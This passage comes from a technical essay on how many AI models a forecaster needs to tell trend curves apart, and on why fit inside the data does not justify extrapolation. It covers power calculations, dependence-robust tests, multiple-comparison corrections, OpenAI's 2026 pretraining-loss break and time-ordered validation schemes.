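This gives 196 observations for $d=0.2$ and 31 for $d=0.5$. Fifteen observations are enough only if $d$ is about 0.72, or 0.78 with the stricter critical value for a sample this small. The empirical likelihood test doesn't lower these numbers, because Jiang and colleagues show that its power in large samples depends on $d\sqrt n$ in the same way. In the example, $d$ was 0.35. If that were the true value, the forecaster would need 63 models, and a test on 15 would detect the difference only 28% of the time.

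To see what $d$ means for two curves, suppose curve A is exactly right, curve B is off by $\delta$ (up or down) for every model, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. B's squared error minus A's is then

$$(\varepsilon\pm\delta)^2-\varepsilon^2=\delta^2\pm2\delta\varepsilon,$$

which has mean $\delta^2$ and standard deviation $2\delta\sigma$. So $d=\delta/2\sigma$, and the number of observations needed is about $31\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$. If B's mean squared error is 20% higher than A's, that comes to 157. Fifteen models suffice only if B's mean squared error is about three times A's.

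If time horizons have noise of half a doubling, B would have to be wrong by a factor of 1.65 for a typical model. An exponential and the logistic that matches its early part differ by that factor only once the exponential reaches 65% of the logistic's ceiling. For most models on the chart, the gap would be much smaller.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. If the true $d$ is 0.2, a test on 15 models is significant about 12% of the time, and only when the estimated $d$ exceeds 0.51. Every significant estimate in the right direction is therefore at least 2.5 times the true value.

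### Ashley's simulations

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, asked how much held-out data economists need to show that one forecast beats another. Ashley simulated a million pairs of error series from equally accurate forecasts and found the ratio of mean squared errors that only 5% of pairs exceeded. An observed ratio must exceed this value to be significant in a one-sided test. The table gives the values for normal errors with no correlation over time.

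| Held-out observations | Uncorrelated forecasts | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.18 | 2.77 | 1.69 |
| 20 | 2.16 | 1.96 | 1.41 |
| 40 | 1.70 | 1.59 | 1.27 |
| 80 | 1.45 | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| 160 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.12 |

The correlations are between the errors of the two forecasts. Two trend curves scored on the same AI model share that model's measurement error, so the last column is often the relevant one. Even in that column, with 15 models, the worse curve's mean squared error would have to be about 50% higher to tell the curves apart. Correlation between successive errors usually raises the required ratio. If that correlation is 0.5 in both series, the last column's ratio for 20 observations rises from 1.41 to 1.52.

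Ashley concludes that a 20% improvement typically needs more than 100 held-out observations to be statistically significant, and that far fewer than 40 are unlikely to be adequate. (Ashley counts a ratio of 1.2 as a 20% improvement, which is a 17% reduction.) These figures are minimums, because a true ratio exactly at the threshold would produce a significant result only about half the time. In one of Ashley's real examples, a model of stock prices had a 16% lower mean squared error than a no-change forecast over 96 quarters, but the difference narrowly missed significance at the 5% level.

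### Fifteen models, fewer independent results

The calculation above assumed independent observations. Suppose instead that the 15 models come from five companies, three from each, and that error differences within a company have a correlation $\rho$. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) explains that correlation within groups of $M$ observations multiplies the variance of an average by the Moulton factor, $1+(M-1)\rho$. The same happens with repeated runs on one task. With $M=3$ and $\rho=0.5$, the factor is 2, so the 15 models carry as much information as 7.5 independent ones. The smallest $d$ that the test can reliably detect rises from 0.72 to about 1.0.

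Companies also adopt similar training methods at about the same time, as they did with reasoning models. If every pair of models has a correlation of $\rho=0.2$, whichever companies they come from, 15 models provide about as much information as four independent ones. Adding more models then helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho=5$.

Shared measurement errors add further dependence between the data points. Ho and colleagues estimate all capabilities and benchmark difficulties jointly, so an error in one benchmark's difficulty affects every model tested on it. METR notes that performance is correlated across models, which makes comparisons between two models somewhat more precise than their separate error bars imply. An error that lengthens every horizon by the same proportion does not affect a comparison of exponential and logistic curves, since either curve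 can be scaled up to match. But METR's change of task suite in January lowered the older estimates and raised the newer ones, and an error that varies with date can look like a real bend in the trend.

### Series that contain only records

Many frontier series include a model only if it beats every earlier one, which leaves few data points. Epoch AI calls this rule "SOTA on release", where SOTA means state of the art. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* draws the frontier from 26 models in METR's results file, but only record-setting models can affect the line. When METR changed its task suite, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and the number of state-of-the-art models fell from 17 to 11.

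METR also selects which models to measure. According to *How to game the METR plot*, it adds models mainly when it expects them to push the frontier. METR itself gives broader reasons, including risk assessment, research questions and curiosity, and warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

Including only models that set a record biases their measured scores upwards. Suppose the record on the ECI is 150 and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. A new model whose true level is also 150 enters the series half the time, and when it does, its score is on average 1.6 points too high. A model whose true level is 148 enters 16% of the time, with a score that is on average 3 points too high. A model whose true level is 156 almost always enters, with almost no bias. The bias is largest when progress is slow. Selection also makes successive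 observations dependent, because a record inflated by noise raises the score that later models must beat.

A series of only record-setting models causes a more serious problem when choosing between an exponential and a logistic curve. If progress stopped, the series would not show a plateau as a row of flat points, because it would gain few new points, or only lucky ones. The forecaster would therefore have the least data in the period when the two curves differ most. A series of all major releases would avoid this, but it would describe typical new models rather than the best available.

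### Standard errors that allow for dependence

If the forecaster knows which observations belong together, **clustered standard errors** can account for the correlation. For the average error difference $\bar\xi$, with $n$ models in $G$ groups, the estimated variance is

$$\widehat{\text{Var}}(\bar\xi)=\frac{G}{G-1}\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(\xi_i-\bar\xi)\Big)^2.$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within a group before squaring, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other. The formula allows any pattern of correlation or uneven noise within a group but assumes that different groups are uncorrelated. An advance that reaches all the companies at once violates this assumption.

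The formula also needs many groups. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that tests based on it can reject far too often in finite samples, and they recommend also using a form of the wild bootstrap that keeps groups intact. With five equal groups, the clustered test amounts to a $t$-test on five company averages, so its critical value should be about 2.78 instead of 1.96. If the correlation within companies is 0.5, the $d$ needed for 80% power is about 1.4, about twice the original 0.72.

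When the dependence runs through time, **autocorrelation-robust standard errors** estimate it from the data. They replace the variance of the error differences with

$$\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_j\,\hat\gamma_j,$$

where $\hat\gamma_j$ is the estimated covariance between differences $j$ places apart and $w_j$ is a weight, usually smaller for longer gaps. In this formula $M$ is the number of gaps included. A short series contains too little information to estimate many of these covariances well.

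Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, measured the problem by simulation. With 25 evaluation points and forecasts 12 steps ahead, the original Diebold–Mariano test rejected a true hypothesis of equal accuracy about 35% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With forecasts one step ahead, it rejected 6% to 7% of the time. This matters for AI trends because a forecaster who wants to look a year ahead has to use long-range errors, which overlap.

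"Fixed-smoothing" tests largely fix the problem of false rejections. They include many covariances and raise the critical value to allow for the noise in estimating them. In the same difficult setting, they rejected 5% to 8% of the time. For 15 observations, the default rule for one of these tests gives a critical value of about 3.2.

Changing the critical value cannot make up for having too little data, though. Even with 75 points, the tests in Shin and Schor's main power comparison detected a real difference only 5% to 13% of the time. With 1,000 points, the best of them detected it 63% to 81% of the time. Their data came from a stable process, so detection rates could well be lower in a fast-changing field.

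### Vuong's test for panel data

Using individual task results instead of one horizon per model gives more observations. These results form **panel data**, in which the same units (here tasks) appear in several periods (here successive AI models). Hahn, Liao and colleagues (2026) extended Vuong's test to such data in *Model Selection in Panel Data Models*.

Panel models often give each unit its own parameter, such as a separate difficulty for each task. Each parameter fits some of the noise in its unit's few observations, which in the simplest case raises the maximised log-likelihood by about one half. With hundreds of units, the total gain becomes as large as the random variation in the comparison, so Vuong's original statistic is biased.

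Suppose one statistical model gives each of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite its own difficulty, while another gives one difficulty to each of about 80 task families. The first model's extra parameters inflate its summed log-likelihood by about $(228-80)/2=74$ relative to the second's. With 14 AI models there are 3,192 task results, and if the log ratio for each has a standard deviation of 0.4, the sum has a standard deviation of about 23. The bias alone therefore adds about 3.3 to the test statistic, which would make the first model look clearly better even if the two were tied.

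Hahn and colleagues estimate this bias for each model and subtract it from the log-likelihood. They also correct the variance estimate, which is too large when the two models nearly coincide. The corrected statistic is approximately standard normal whether the models are nonnested or overlapping, so the comparison needs no preliminary test. They leave out the classical nested case, in which both models use the same form of likelihood. That seems to exclude comparing a straight line with a two-segment line when both use the same task difficulties.

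The theory requires many units and many periods, and 14 periods is not many. The variance formula also adds up the variances of the units without their covariances, but an AI model that is unusually good for its date will probably do better than expected on many tasks at once. The 228 tasks help to measure each model precisely, but a comparison of trends over time still depends on 14 release dates.

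### The cost of trying many curves

So far the forecaster has compared two curves chosen in advance. In practice, eight functional forms, three start dates, two rules for which models to include and two scales would give 96 possible analyses. The start date alone can change the result a great deal. METR reports doubling times of 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures, with four ways of preparing the data and five forecast distances, although it chose six months as the main distance beforehand.

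If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Analyses of the same AI models are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Eight curves make 28 pairs, so the $p$-value for each pair must be below 0.0018. For $d=0.5$, this raises the number of observations needed from 31 to 63.

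The Bonferroni correction is often too strict because it ignores the similarity of the tests. White's **reality check**, which Corradi and Swanson (2005), in *Predictive Density Evaluation*, review, takes the similarity into account. The forecaster names one curve as the benchmark, such as METR's exponential, and asks whether any competitor predicts better. If $L_{k,i}$ is the squared error of curve $k$ on held-out observation $i$ and curve 1 is the benchmark, the statistic is the largest advantage among $m$ curves:

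$$S=\max_{k=2,\dots,m}\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(L_{1,i}-L_{k,i}\big).$$

To find out how large this maximum gets by luck, the forecaster resamples the data many times in blocks of neighbouring observations, which preserves the dependence over time. Each time, the forecaster subtracts each curve's original average advantage from its resampled one and records the largest difference. $S$ is significant only if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. If seven competitors all equalled the benchmark and their results were independent, the best of them would pass an ordinary one-sided test 30% of the time. The correct threshold in that case is 2.44 standard errors instead of 1.64.

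Adding very poor curves to the list weakens the test, because they raise the threshold without having any chance of winning. Corradi and Swanson describe a refinement by Hansen that reduces this problem. All the curves must also predict the same held-out observations on the same scale, so the test can cover different start dates for the fit, but not a search over which AI models to score.

The **model confidence set**, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, needs no benchmark. The forecaster starts with all the curves and tests whether their expected errors are equal. If the test rejects equality, the forecaster drops the worst curve and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. In large samples, the surviving set contains the best curve with a chosen probability, such as 95%. With 15 models, the set might well contain all eight curves, which would correctly show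 that the data can't distinguish them. Both methods rely on resampling or on large-sample theory, so the shortage of data limits both.

### When a small sample is enough

A small sample can be enough to choose between two curves if the difference between them is large and consistent. On METR's original suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 56 minutes in February 2025. A straight line in minutes through those two points gives negative horizons for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Negative horizons are impossible, so we can reject that line without data from 196 models.

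Consistent wins by one curve can also be convincing evidence. If two curves are equally likely to win on each of 15 independent models, the chance that one of them wins all 15 is about 0.006%. A split of 12 to 3 or more lopsided has a probability of 3.5%, so it would pass at the 5% level, while 11 to 4 would not. This test counts wins and ignores their size, so it does not test average squared error. If only the five companies are independent, the chance that one curve wins on all five company averages is 6.25%, which is too high to pass. One curve would have to win in at least six independent groups.

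A forecaster can decide between two curves with a small sample of models if the difference in prediction error is large compared with its variation, appears across enough groups that don't share their errors, and remains when any one group is removed. The forecaster must also have chosen the curves, dates and scale beforehand, or corrected for having tried several options.

One of Ashley's examples shows why the removal check matters. Over 16 quarters, a model using Kansas City wheat prices predicted US wheat consumption with a 19% lower mean squared error than one using Chicago prices. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.99, and a bootstrap test gave a $p$-value between 0.3% and 3%. But both models had an extreme error in the same quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the improvement fell to 15% and the median $p$-value was 8%.

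Early evidence from a few points can still turn out to be right. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first report suggested a faster trend from 2024, with a doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. The January estimate of 89 days supports the faster trend, but it reuses models from 2024 and many of the same tasks. Only the models released after that first report appeared in March 2025 are new evidence.

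## Why does accuracy inside the data not license a forecast beyond it?

Even if a forecaster has enough AI models, and a sound test shows that one curve predicts held-out models better than another, that curve could still be badly wrong about 2030. The two curves can nearly coincide over the observed dates and separate later, in which case the better curve's advantage in the test is tiny or accidental. The process that produced the data can also change after the last observation, so that even a curve that was right until then becomes wrong.

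### Curves that separate later

Write $E=H_0e^{kt}$ for an exponential trend in the time horizon. The logistic curve that follows it early on is $H=E/(1+E/K)$, where $K$ is the ceiling. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives the gap between them:

$$\ln E-\ln H=\ln\left(1+\frac{E}{K}\right).$$

When the exponential is at a tenth of the ceiling, the gap is 0.095. Ten doublings later, the exponential is at 102 times the ceiling and the gap is 4.64, so the exponential forecasts a horizon about a hundred times as long as the other curve does. Ten doublings take a little under six years at METR's long-run doubling time of 212 days, or about two and a half years at the 89 days METR estimates from 2024 onwards.

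Suppose the exponential is true and the measurement noise has standard deviation $s$. By the earlier calculation for two curves a fixed distance apart, a gap of $g$ makes the logistic's squared error larger than the exponential's by $g^2$ on average, with a standard deviation of $2sg$. If the 95% interval for a horizon is a factor of two either way, $s$ is about 0.35. At the 10% point, the average difference is 0.009, with a standard deviation of 0.067. The table gives the number of observations needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the earlier power formula and assuming the gap is the same for every observation.

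| Doublings after the 10% point | Gap in natural logarithms | Exponential divided by logistic | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 1.1 | 423 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.2 | 116 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 1.4 | 34 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.64 | 103 | 1 |

The last rows apply a large-sample formula to samples that are too small for it, but the pattern is right. One model from five doublings later is more useful for choosing between the curves than a hundred models from the 10% point.

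The curves are harder to tell apart in real data than in the first row, because most models on a trend chart come from earlier dates, when the gap between the curves was smaller. Suppose 15 models arrive one doubling time apart and the newest is at the 10% point. The gap is 0.049 for the second-newest model and 0.025 for the third-newest. A forecaster would need about 4,700 models over the same period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

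Even that figure assumes that the forecaster knows both curves in advance. In practice the forecaster refits them, which moves each closer to the data. (If every observation sat at the same gap, refitting would shift the curve by that amount and remove the gap.) Suppose the logistic is the true curve in the 15-model series. Refitting the exponential's level and slope removes about 59% of the summed squared gap, which raises the required number of models to about 11,500. If the exponential is the true curve, refitting the logistic pushes its ceiling towards infinity and makes it match the exponential exactly, so no number of models is enough to tell them apart.

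With only 15 models at this spacing, a forecaster comparing squared errors would have to wait until the logistic is at about 96% of its ceiling to reach 80% power. A test designed to detect exactly this bend reaches that power earlier, at about three quarters of the ceiling. By then the levelling-off that the forecaster wanted to predict has mostly happened.

A simulation study from another field shows the same problem with far cleaner data. Osei (2026), in *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, measured how a gap in fairness between two groups grows with the prediction error $\sigma$ of the system that allocates resources to them. Osei first varied $\sigma$ from 0 to 3, with 100 simulated datasets at each value, and compared five functional forms. A power law had an exponent of 0.97, which is almost a straight line. The saturating forms fitted measurably better.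 One of them was

$$c\,\big(1-e^{-\sigma/\tau}\big),$$

where $c$ is the ceiling and $\tau$ sets how soon the curve approaches it. Its fitted $\tau$ was 8.3, far outside the tested range, so Osei did not conclude that the gap saturates. Osei then extended the range to 20. The straight line's typical error was now 30 times that of the best form, and $\tau$ fell to 3.95.

According to Osei's final fit, a straight line that was correct at $\sigma=3$ would have been too high by a factor of 3.6 at $\sigma=20$. The saturating form was the better choice even on the short range, but its first estimate of $\tau$ implies a ceiling about 1.8 times too high, so choosing the right family did not give a reliable forecast. Osei could test the forecast by running the simulation at higher values of $\sigma$, while an AI forecaster has to wait for future models.

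### Why reweighting does not help

Statisticians have a standard remedy for predictions about a population that differs from the sample. Let $p(t)$ be the density of dates in the data and $q(t)$ the density of dates in the forecast, and let $\ell(t)$ be a curve's expected squared error at date $t$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forecast}}\big[\ell(t)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\frac{q(t)}{p(t)}\,\ell(t)\right].$$

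The forecaster weights each held-out error by $q/p$, so that observations resembling the ones to be predicted count for more.

Reweighting the errors works if the two ranges overlap, but it makes the average less precise. Suppose 10 of a researcher's 100 training runs are large, and the target population is half large runs. Each large run gets a weight of 5 and each small one a weight of 0.56, and the weighted average is about as precise as an ordinary average of 36 runs. If nine tenths of the target population is large, it is about as precise as an average of 12. If every run in the target population is larger than any in the data, the formula breaks down, because $p$ is zero wherever $q$ is positive. The same happens with future release dates, where every observed model gets a weight of zero, whichever curve the forecaster is scoring.

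Giving extra weight to the newest models estimates the error for recent dates, not future ones, and leaves fewer effective observations. Using pretraining loss instead of date as the horizontal axis may restore some overlap between future models and the data, since a model released in 2028 could have a loss well inside today's range. But Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that the date still matters. It predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from their base models' loss and their release dates. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If that continued, a curve that used loss alone would be about 14 points too low after two years, even for models whose loss was within the range of the data.

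### What assumptions about slope and curvature buy

A forecast beyond the data needs some assumption about how the future relates to the observed period. Assuming an exponential trend is very strong, since it fixes the curve at every future date. Weaker assumptions give a range of forecasts instead of one.

Let $f(t)$ be the logarithm of the horizon and $T$ the date of the last observation. If the slope of $f$ stays between $m$ and $M$, then $u$ years later

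$$f(T)+mu\;\le\;f(T+u)\;\le\;f(T)+Mu.$$

If the forecaster instead knows the current slope $b$ and assumes that the curvature $f''$ stays between $-c$ and $c$, the forecast is $f(T)+bu$, give or take $\tfrac12cu^2$. This band is narrower at first than the one from a limit on the slope, but it widens with the square of $u$ rather than in proportion to $u$.

In their work on what they call extrapolation-aware inference, Niklas Pfister and Peter Bühlmann take these limits from the data. They assume that a derivative of some chosen order stays, outside the observed range, between the smallest and largest values it takes inside. As a rough illustration for AI, METR's doubling times of 196 days (from 2019) and 89 days (from 2024) correspond to slopes of 1.9 and 4.1 doublings a year. If future slopes stay between those two, the highest forecast is almost five times the lowest after one year and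 about 100 times after three. This range reflects the spread of past growth rates, but at three years it is already close to useless for planning.

Even a band this wide can miss the truth. At the 10% point, the logistic's slope is still 91% of its initial value. Assuming that slopes stay within the range seen so far would imply at least 9.1 doublings over the next ten doubling times, but the logistic produces only 3.4. Limits on curvature fail in the same way, because the logistic's curvature at its midpoint is three times its largest value before the 10% point. Such an assumption therefore rules out a nearby ceiling before anyone has looked at a future model.

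An assumption about the direction of change may be easier to defend than one about its size. If growth never speeds up, the current exponential is an upper limit on future horizons. If the best available model never gets worse, today's horizon is a lower limit. Any horizon between these limits remains possible, including those forecast by the exponential and the logistic. Held-out error from before $T$ cannot show whether any of these assumptions holds after $T$.

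### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

In the cases so far, the true curve stayed the same but was hard to identify. In OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, the process itself appears to change.

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements of the base models behind 13 of its systems, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on one fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. The two-segment line from Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, which leaves out an unreleased internal model, falls by 0.022 a year before its break in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it. The exact ratio between the slopes is uncertain. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

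A straight line fitted at the end of 2025 would have given a forecast that was off by 0.10 by November 2026, nine months after the break. Over those nine months, the old slope implies a further fall of 0.017 and the new one a fall of 0.117. The error is larger than the old trend's movement over the previous four years. Cross-validation on the models from 2022 to 2025 could not have revealed it, because every held-out model came from before the break.

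The first segment was not a steady process either. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a fall of 0.08 in one step. Mowshowitz notes that the main exception to the near-plateau after GPT-4 was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore repeated an improvement that GPT-4.5 had already reached. The slope of 0.022 a year averages one early drop and a long flat stretch, and probably does not describe what was happening inside OpenAI in any particular year.

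### Competing explanations

Pretraining research may have become permanently faster. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If AI systems contribute a growing share of that research, the new slope could last or steepen.

In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic account, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied a backlog of research all at once. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI would also have had spare computing power, which it could use in a few successively larger training runs. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra leave room for this, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. On gw's account,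 the loss falls quickly until the backlog is used up, then more slowly again. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true. It explains both the long plateau and the break.

The measurements might also be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer encodes the same code in 5% fewer tokens, each token contains more information, and an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96. That would hide real progress and make the years before 2026 look too flat, but it would not produce the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out set is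 small. This matters less than it would if the models were tested on different texts, because much of the sampling error cancels when one compares them on the same text.

Ord has also raised the problem that the test set consists of code and recent models train more heavily on code, so a lower loss might reflect a different mix of training data rather than better prediction in general. Raschka expects some future pretraining gains to come from finding the right share of code. However, Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and miscellaneous data and found that the three correlate strongly across the 19 open-weight models. This is only moderately reassuring about OpenAI, because Ivanov's models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters and larger models tend to predict everything better. The correlation could therefore be strong even if one company had shifted its data towards code.

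These explanations lead to very different forecasts. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new slope and 33 months at the old one. If the backlog account is right, the best guide may be the average slope over the plateau and the catch-up together. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to a loss of 0.76 in the second half of 2026, that average is roughly 0.043 a year, which gives about 17 months. The new slope cannot last long in any case, because continuing it from 0.76 would bring the loss to zero, an impossible value, in under five years.

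Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, provides a partial check. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR attributes some of this difference to earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so their values and slopes are not directly comparable. Still, gw's account would lead us to expect a weaker break at a company without a long plateau. Some acceleration at both companies suggests that the backlog does not fully explain it.

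The same ambiguity arises with capability scores. METR had published a chart of scores for Anthropic's models, on a scale related to the ECI, and fitted a trend that roughly doubled in slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it in several ways. The alternatives amount to choices of $J$ and $c$ in

$$y=a+bt+J\,\mathbf{1}[t\ge\tau]+c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[t\ge\tau]$ is 0 before the date $\tau$ and 1 from then on. A jump $J$ raises every later score once, while a change of slope $c$ adds more each year. METR argued against a jump alone. With a jump at the larger Claude Mythos models, dprkay found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well, and moving the change ten weeks later made it 1.69 times. For a trend that used to rise by 15 points a year, slopes of 1.63 and 2 times the old one differ by 5.6 points a year. After three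 years the forecasts are 17 points apart, minus whatever the jump contributed. The error bars on the scores are wide, and dprkay allows that the whole pattern could be noise.

### When a regularity can support a forecast

Still, people often extrapolate successfully. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead from a finite record because the motions of the Earth and Moon follow a mechanism that does not change with the date. A pattern that has held over many orders of magnitude also deserves more trust than one that has held over a factor of two, even if nobody can explain it. METR's horizon trend covered about ten doublings between 2019 and 2025, a factor of more than a thousand, through many changes in how companies build models.

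The second half of this reply can be made more exact with an argument from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Suppose a trend has lasted for $n$ doublings, and that now is a random moment in its total life. The probability that it lasts for at least $m$ more is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

With $n=10$, that is 91% for one more doubling and 50% for ten more. So a long record supports a short forecast much more strongly than it supports a long one. Even these odds are probably too high, because they assume that we observe the trend at a random moment. Forecasters instead pick out trends that have been unusually regular so far, and they may start the series at a date that makes it look regular.

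A record of smooth growth is also weaker evidence of a stable mechanism than it seems. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break to match the one in OpenAI's loss, yet the causes of the capability growth changed. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly moves. The balance between these two sources of progress would have varied over time at OpenAI. If they are right, one source happened to take over as the other slowed, which kept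 the total fairly smooth, but that gives no assurance that another source will be ready the next time one slows.

Around the time reasoning models arrived, progress sped up on three of Epoch AI's four measures. On the fourth, an index built from the benchmark WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models there get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A steady trend on one measure may therefore reflect the particular measure as much as AI progress.

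Knowing the mechanism helps more than a long record does, though it may not answer everything a forecaster wants to know. Before the wider simulation had run, Osei could show that the fairness gap had to level off, because each person's allocation lies between 0 and 1. This ruled out a straight line as a long-range forecast. It did not show where the gap would level off, and the limit Osei proved was higher than the level the simulations reached. We can use the same kind of reasoning to show that a language model's loss on ordinary text cannot reach zero, but not how close it can get.

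Understanding the mechanism behind a trend can at least help a forecaster divide it into parts and consider each separately. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data raised the compute efficiency of pretraining by a factor of 12.0, and better models raised it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to a factor of about 44 in six years, or growth of 88% a year. If the gains from data stopped and the gains from models continued at the same average pace, growth would drop to 24% a year.

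Patel and Han have no particular reason to expect such a stall, though they think it possible if companies run short of new text and synthetic data proves a poor substitute. They also think automated researchers could speed up the work on data. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models than for the small ones they trained, so applying their split between data and models to frontier models is itself an extrapolation.

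## Which validation schemes bear on a forecast?

A forecaster can test a curve by going back to an earlier date, forecasting from the data available then, and checking the forecast against what followed. Unlike random folds, this always tests extrapolation. Still, no score computed from past data can rule out a break in the trend after the last observation.

### Expanding-window validation

The method has five steps:

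1. Choose a forecast distance $h$, such as six months, and a first cutoff that leaves enough earlier data to fit every curve.
2. Fit each curve to the observations up to the cutoff.
3. Predict the observation $h$ after the cutoff and record the squared error.
4. Move the cutoff forward, keep all the older observations, and repeat until the data run out.
5. Average each curve's squared errors.

For $n$ equally spaced observations with a first cutoff after observation $L$, the score is

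$$\text{EW}(h)=\frac{1}{n-h-L+1}\sum_{c=L}^{n-h}\big(y_{c+h}-\hat y_{c+h\mid c}\big)^2,$$

where $\hat y_{c+h\mid c}$ is the forecast from the first $c$ observations.

A short series without noise shows how expanding-window forecasting differs from leaving out single points. Suppose eight half-yearly scores are 100, 101, 102, 103, 104, 107, 110 and 113, so that growth triples after the fifth. The candidates are a straight line and a two-segment line whose break may fall on any observation date. Each expanding-window forecast is for one year ahead, and the first uses only the first four scores.

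| | Leave-one-out mean squared error | Expanding-window mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.7 | 13.1 |
| Two-segment line | 0 | 6.7 |

The two-segment line has zero leave-one-out error because the break can be located from the remaining seven scores, whichever one we remove. A forecaster with only the early scores could not have known about the break, so both curves miss by 2 points when fitted to the first four scores and by 4 points when fitted to the first five. Only the last cutoff includes a score from after the break, and there the two-segment line predicts the final score of 113 exactly, while the straight line predicts 108.6. The two-segment line therefore has the lower forecast error overall, entirely because of that one forecast.

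A fair test of a forecast must also exclude later revisions to the data. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, point out that economists have successive published versions of figures such as GDP. AI measures are revised too. METR's new task suite lowered GPT-4's horizon years after the model's release, and each new benchmark can shift old ECI scores. Fitting the curves to today's values for 2024 therefore uses information that nobody had then.

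Clark and McCracken's survey also covers two alternatives, a rolling window that drops the oldest observation whenever it adds a new one and a fixed window that fits the curve only once. In all three schemes, an earlier first cutoff gives more forecasts to score but makes the early fits less precise.

### Leave-future-out scoring

A Bayesian model starts from a prior distribution over its parameters and updates it with data. Its forecast is a probability distribution, so the score can also take account of how confident the forecast was. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, add up the log density that the model gave to what happened next:

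$$\sum_{i=L}^{N-M}\log p\big(y_{i+1},\dots,y_{i+M}\mid y_1,\dots,y_i\big).$$

$N$ is the length of the series, $L$ is the smallest number of observations required for a forecast, and $M$ is the number of future observations predicted together. A higher score is better. If a model forecasts an ECI of 150 and the result is 155, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 scores −4.7 and one with a standard deviation of 5 scores −3.0, though the squared error is 25 in both cases.

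Refitting a Bayesian model at every cutoff can be slow. Bürkner and colleagues therefore keep the parameter values sampled at the last fit and reweight them by how well they predicted the observations since. They refit only when the weights become too uneven. On 98 yearly water levels of Lake Huron, with the first 20 kept for fitting, they needed three refits for 78 forecasts. The approximation scored −93.6, and refitting at every cutoff scored −93.5. Leave-one-out cross-validation scored −88.9, which was too optimistic because it used later years to predict earlier ones. Their simulations showed the same bias, particularly for series with a trend. With 15 AI models and simple curves, exact refitting is usually quick enough.

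### Testing the difference between two forecasts

The Diebold–Mariano test has the same basic form as the Rivers and Vuong test of equal accuracy, but its variance allows for correlation between neighbouring forecasts. If $d_c$ is the error difference at cutoff $c$, the statistic for $P$ forecasts is

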